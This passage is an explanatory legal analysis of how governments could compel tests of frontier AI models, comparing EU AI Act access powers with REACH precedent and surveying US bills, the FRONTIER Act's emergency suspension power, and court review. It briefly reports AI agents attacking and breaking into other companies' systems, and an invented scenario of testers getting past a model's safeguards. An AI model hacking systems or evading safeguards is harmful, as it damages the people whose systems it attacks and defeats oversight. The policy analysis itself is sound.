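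The Commission has since talked about stronger measures. Asked by a journalist on 11 September about that summer's attacks by AI agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, and it does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92.

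### Which REACH conditions would carry over

The Board of Appeal's conditions interpret REACH and do not bind a court that is reading the AI Act. But the Board derived them partly from proportionality, which applies to every EU institution. They would probably carry over as follows:

| REACH condition | Access to check compliance | Access to investigate systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Potential risk | Not required | Probably required, with evidence about this model or a close predecessor |
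| Need to clarify it | Article 92 requires that the information already obtained be insufficient | Probably required, because unnecessary access would be disproportionate |
| Realistic prospect of better risk management | Easily met, because the Commission can order the developer to comply | Probably required, but the Commission's power to restrict a model helps it |

The compliance route resembles a demand for missing standard data. If a developer of a systemic-risk model has not tested it properly, the Commission can evaluate the model without first showing that it is dangerous. Compliance is therefore the easier ground to defend, but the evaluation must then be limited to what the Commission needs to assess compliance.

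The third condition would be the hardest for the agency in the hypothetical order to meet, because that agency cannot block a release. The Commission can, so it can explain what it would do with a bad result. It would still have to answer the argument that succeeded for carbon tetrachloride, that existing controls are adequate. An AI developer would point to its safeguards, and the Commission would need a specific reason to doubt them.

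Suppose the developer in the hypothetical order has just released its new model in the EU. An access request might read as follows. The text is invented, including the facts about the safeguards:

> The AI Office requests access to the developer's new model under Article 92 of the AI Act, to investigate whether the model can attack computer networks without human help. The developer's previous model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and outside testers twice got past that model's safeguards. In reply to a request under Article 91, the developer sent results only for a version saved six weeks before training ended, and declined to test the safeguards on the final version. If customers could use the model to carry out an attack, the Commission may require stronger safeguards or restrict the model. The AI Office requests access through an API for 30 days from 1 June, with and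 without safeguards. It does not request source code, because the AI Office can answer the question without that code. If the developer does not provide access, the Commission may fine it under Article 101.

The two failures of the previous model's safeguards matter most in this draft. Without them, the Commission would be in much the same position as ECHA was with carbon tetrachloride. The developer could reply that it has since rebuilt the safeguards, but it would need test results to support this, and it has declined to produce any. The request is also easier to defend as the least onerous option because it leaves out the source code.

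Evaluating the model after release would save the developer the $3 million that a 30-day delay would cost. But customers would be using the model during those 30 days, and someone might exploit a serious flaw before the evaluators found it.

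## How an AI testing statute could assign the findings

The hypothetical order follows the chemicals statute, so the agency has to make findings about one model. Congress could write an AI law differently. It could require tests of every model in a defined class, so that officials only have to show that a model belongs to it. It could let an agency order a test whenever it needs information, or make the agency ask a judge. The choice affects what a developer can take to court and how long the dispute lasts:

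| Who has to find what | What a developer could challenge | Likely length of the dispute | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency finds that the model belongs to a class | Membership, the agency's rules or the statute's constitutionality | A year or more for the rules, but tests usually go ahead meanwhile | Tests of harmless models; dangerous models just outside the class |
| The agency finds a risk in each model | The evidence about that model | Six months to more than two years | Dangerous models that gave no warning |
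| The agency finds a need for information | The gap in the information and the choice of test | Six months to more than two years | Tests of little value; orders that fail for want of an explanation |
| A judge finds that the test is justified | The agency's evidence, before the test starts | Days or weeks | Refusals because the danger is hard to prove |

These times are rough estimates. The D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and the court cancelled the EPA's order to test a solvent on quail more than two years after the agency issued it.

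### Tests for a defined class

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the simplest version in September 2025. Under their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, anyone who develops a model using more than 10^26 training operations must take part in a testing programme run by the Energy Department. The department can also ask for the model's code, weights and training data. Nobody has to find that a particular model may be dangerous, so the model in the hypothetical order, with 3×10^26 operations, would qualify on that number alone.

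A developer could still dispute whether its model is over the threshold. If it used 0.9×10^26 operations for the initial training and 0.2×10^26 to refine the model afterwards, it could argue that the model is exempt, because the definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not mention later rounds of training. But few developers would break the law to get a ruling, because the fine is at least $1 million a day, or at least $30 million over 30 days, while complying with the hypothetical order would cost $7 million.

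A developer could sue before refusing, and it might have a good constitutional argument. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, because a hotel could not get a neutral review of the demand before facing a penalty. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't provide for that review either, and a developer's model weights are worth far more than a hotel's guest records.

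The bill also sets no time limit for an evaluation. It bars a developer from releasing a model unless the developer takes part in the programme, but does not define taking part. If the developer has to wait for the final report, the department could hold up a release indefinitely by working slowly. If the developer only has to hand over the model, it could release it the next day. The APA lets a court order an agency to finish something it has unreasonably delayed, but the lawsuit could easily take longer than the evaluation.

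The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with the option of 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That protects developers from government delays, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the NSA was too busy to test it.

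The Commerce Department would decide by regulation which models the act covers. Developers could challenge that regulation as arbitrary, and one ruling would settle the criteria for the whole industry. Gottheimer wants the government to do the reviews because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to take its place.

### Audits and private verifiers

Illinois has already enacted a duty for a class of developers, although it requires an audit instead of a test. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that it goes further than the laws in California and New York. Frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level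 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. A developer that promised little could therefore pass easily. No state agency has to make a finding about any model. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so a developer accused of skipping the audit would make its case in the attorney general's lawsuit. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

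In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would create a similar duty nationally. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as the closest parallel to the draft's provisions on independent verifiers.

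In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It divides the developers of models above 10^26 operations into three groups by size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about serious safety incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and have an annual audit.
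- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a verifier licensed by Commerce.

The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the verifier has a harder job because it must judge whether the developer's safety practices are adequate. Practices are adequate under the bill if they reduce the risk of catastrophe enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill therefore leaves the difficult finding about safety to a private organisation, while Commerce makes the easy one about the developer's size.

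It is hard to predict which way verifiers would err. Each developer chooses its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it warned the developer and recommended a suitable remedy. A cautious verifier would therefore report every doubt.

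Laws that define a class are also slow to correct. Commerce could raise the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act but not lower them, so it could not cover a small model that had learned hacking from a larger model's answers. The energy secretary could propose a new definition under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution, which the president would normally have to sign.

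### A finding of risk in each model

None of these bills requires an agency to find that a particular model may be dangerous before someone tests it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, comes closest to requiring this in a framework she published on 7 October 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes its call for "heightened review and oversight for systems that exhibit dangerous capabilities". Someone has to test a model before anyone can know that it exhibits such capabilities, which is the circular problem the EPA faced under the 1976 chemicals act. Cantwell would avoid it by having the government and outside experts continuously test every model that the federal standards cover, so a finding of danger would affect only how closely they examined the model.

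Requiring a risk finding could save money by sparing harmless models from testing. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how well the agency can predict which models are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 20 new models a year exceed a training threshold and each has a 2% chance of a serious flaw. As in the earlier calculation, an evaluation costs $7 million and detects half of all serious flaws, and each detection avoids a $1 billion loss.

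| Policy | Cost | Expected benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 models | $140 million | $200 million | $60 million |
| Test the five most suspicious, if they carry 60% of the risk | $35 million | $120 million | $85 million |
| Test five at random | $35 million | $50 million | $15 million |

In this example, the risk finding is worth having if the five models the agency suspects carry more than 47.5% of the risk. Five models chosen at random would carry 25%, so the agency's suspicions have to be about twice as good as chance. An agency could miss that mark when a model's abilities jump suddenly, as GPT-6 Astra's did. The example leaves out the cost of defending each finding in court.

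### A finding that information is needed

The FRONTIER Act would also let Commerce act without evidence that a model is dangerous. At any time, it could require one of the largest developers to obtain an extra assessment that it "determines necessary" to check earlier findings, see whether the developer has made recommended changes, or monitor a significant change in risk. A serious incident or a major change to a model could justify such a demand. This power resembles the one Congress gave the EPA in 2016, but the bill does not require Commerce to publish a statement of need.

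Commerce should put its reasons for these demands in writing even if the bill does not require it. The bill has no special rules for court review of the demands, so the APA's default test would apply. Officials would probably have an easier task than the EPA had in *Vinyl Institute*, but they would still have to defend the reasons they gave when they made the demand.

The developer's best argument would be that an "assessment" does not include 30 days of hacking tests on a new model, because the bill defines the word as a review of a company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions. Commerce would reply that nobody can judge whether precautions are adequate without knowing what the model can do, and that the verifier is entitled to any access to systems that it reasonably needs. Commerce has the stronger argument, but Congress could easily add the words "including tests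 of a frontier model". Even then, a licensed verifier would run the tests, not the government evaluators in the hypothetical order.

A testing power based on need is easy to overuse, because officials can always name something they do not know about a new model. The three purposes in the bill limit the power a little. Congress could limit it more by making Commerce state how the test results would change what it does.

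### A judge's approval

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which its representatives have shown to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October report by Politico, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

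Under the proposal, developers would have to undergo evaluations without any court's involvement, and a judge would act only to block a model. But a judge could approve tests too. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. To get one, they can show that they chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, even if they have no evidence that it broke the law. Under a similar AI law, the agency would show a judge its published criteria and evidence that the model meets them.

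A judge could decide that kind of application in days. Suspending a model would usually take longer because the judge would have to weigh technical evidence from both sides. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon in the same month the company sued. Even that pace would be slow if a model were helping criminals attack hospitals, though courts can issue temporary orders sooner in an emergency.

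Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, because the government twice acted against it in 2026 without asking a judge first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Trigger | Evaluator | Deadline | Court review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Over 10^26 operations | Energy Department | None for an evaluation; programme ends after seven years | No special provision | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
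| American AI Security Act | Commerce regulations | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 | None reported | In two House committees |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold | Private verifiers | None reported | None reported | Superseded by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Audit every year; verifier's report at least every six months | Special rules for emergency orders only | In two House committees since July 2026 |
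| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Registered private evaluators | Periodic; 72 hours to report imminent danger | A judge decides on suspension | Not introduced |
| Cantwell framework | Federal standards, not yet written | Government and private testers | Continuous testing; audit before release | Left open | No bill text |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | Private auditor | Every year from 2028 | The attorney general has to sue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

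Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill after its referral to committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists none for the FRONTIER Act. None of the three federal bills appears to have had a committee vote. All will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Illinois's audits may never begin if the FRONTIER Act passes as written. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including outside auditing. Illinois could argue that its law, SB 315, is not new because it predates the Act, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 315 among the laws the clause targets.

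### When a test becomes a power to block

A mistaken test costs the developer in the hypothetical order $7 million, while a mistaken ban could take the whole product away from the developer and its customers. Congress therefore has good reason to require more evidence for a ban than for a test, as it did when it made the EPA use a different section of TSCA to restrict a chemical. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government needs a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for stopping dangerous releases.

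The American AI Security Act ties testing most closely to blocking a model's release. A developer could generally release its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so a release could be blocked even though Commerce had found only that the model was in a covered class. MeriTalk's account of the bill doesn't mention any requirement that the NSA first find the model dangerous.

A developer could probably challenge such a recommendation in court despite its name. In *Bennett v. Spear*, wildlife officials had written an opinion on how a federal irrigation project would affect two endangered fish. The opinion was formally advice to another agency, but the Supreme Court treated it as final action because it had legal consequences. The developer would still have little reason to sue. At $100,000 for each day of delay, as in the hypothetical order, six months of litigation would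 cost it about $18 million in delay, so it would accept almost any cheaper recommendation.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill blocks a release if the developer does not take part in the tests, but not if the model fails them. If a cooperative developer's model failed every test, the department could only report the results and advise Congress on what to do. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the duty to provide information and the penalty for refusing already amount to a regulatory scheme in practice. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill because it would help the government keep up with what AI systems can do.

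MeriTalk reports that Cantwell's framework would have auditors check that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a model, but her staff have left the means of enforcement for later. A Senate bill from December 2024 would have gone further by creating an office to evaluate models and banning the release of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), but it lapsed.

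### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act separates the two powers. A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who must make a separate finding before suspending the model for long. The secretary must put the facts and main reasons in writing. If Commerce has published relevant test methods, the department must apply them first. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

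The threshold may be lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm can be years away. A developer would object that this reading leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning. Congress could settle the point by requiring that the harm itself be close.

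In an emergency, the secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on current facts. At $100,000 a day, the first 45 days would cost the developer $4.5 million and the full 135 days $13.5 million.

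Courts could not review the evidence for a preliminary order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the preliminary order expire after 45 days, a court might never review the evidence. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, well within this period. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether this would help a developer who said that an order punished it for criticising the government. However, the secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, and the developer would see all the information behind it if it asked for a hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June.

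Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June. The developer would have to show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

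### How much an agency should have to find

Light findings are quicker to make and avoid the circular problem. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, members of Congress pressed harder for mandatory tests before release in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

Opponents can point to the cost of testing models that turn out to be harmless, and to errors in the tests. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has warned that testing before release "is not enough" and wants developers to report problems afterwards too, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. There may also be too few qualified testers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have worried about this, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether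 there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

The risk of political misuse, often given as a reason to demand stronger findings, comes mainly from letting officials choose whom to test. A law that tests every model above a threshold requires almost no findings and gives officials little opportunity to punish a critic. A law that lets officials order tests whenever they need information also requires little, but it allows them to single out one company. Requiring a demanding finding of risk limits that choice only if judges examine the finding carefully, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic's designation shows that they sometimes will not.

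Congress could therefore require stronger findings for heavier burdens. Every model in a published class could undergo a short test, such as the five-day screen described for the hypothetical order, which would delay a release at a cost of about $500,000. The agency would have to state which questions the screen had left unanswered before it could keep the model for the remaining 25 days. It could block the release after that only with evidence that the model was likely to cause serious harm, and a judge should be able to review that evidence within days. A 45-day suspension that no court can review would be hard to justify under such a law, because the agency would already have had the model for 30 days.
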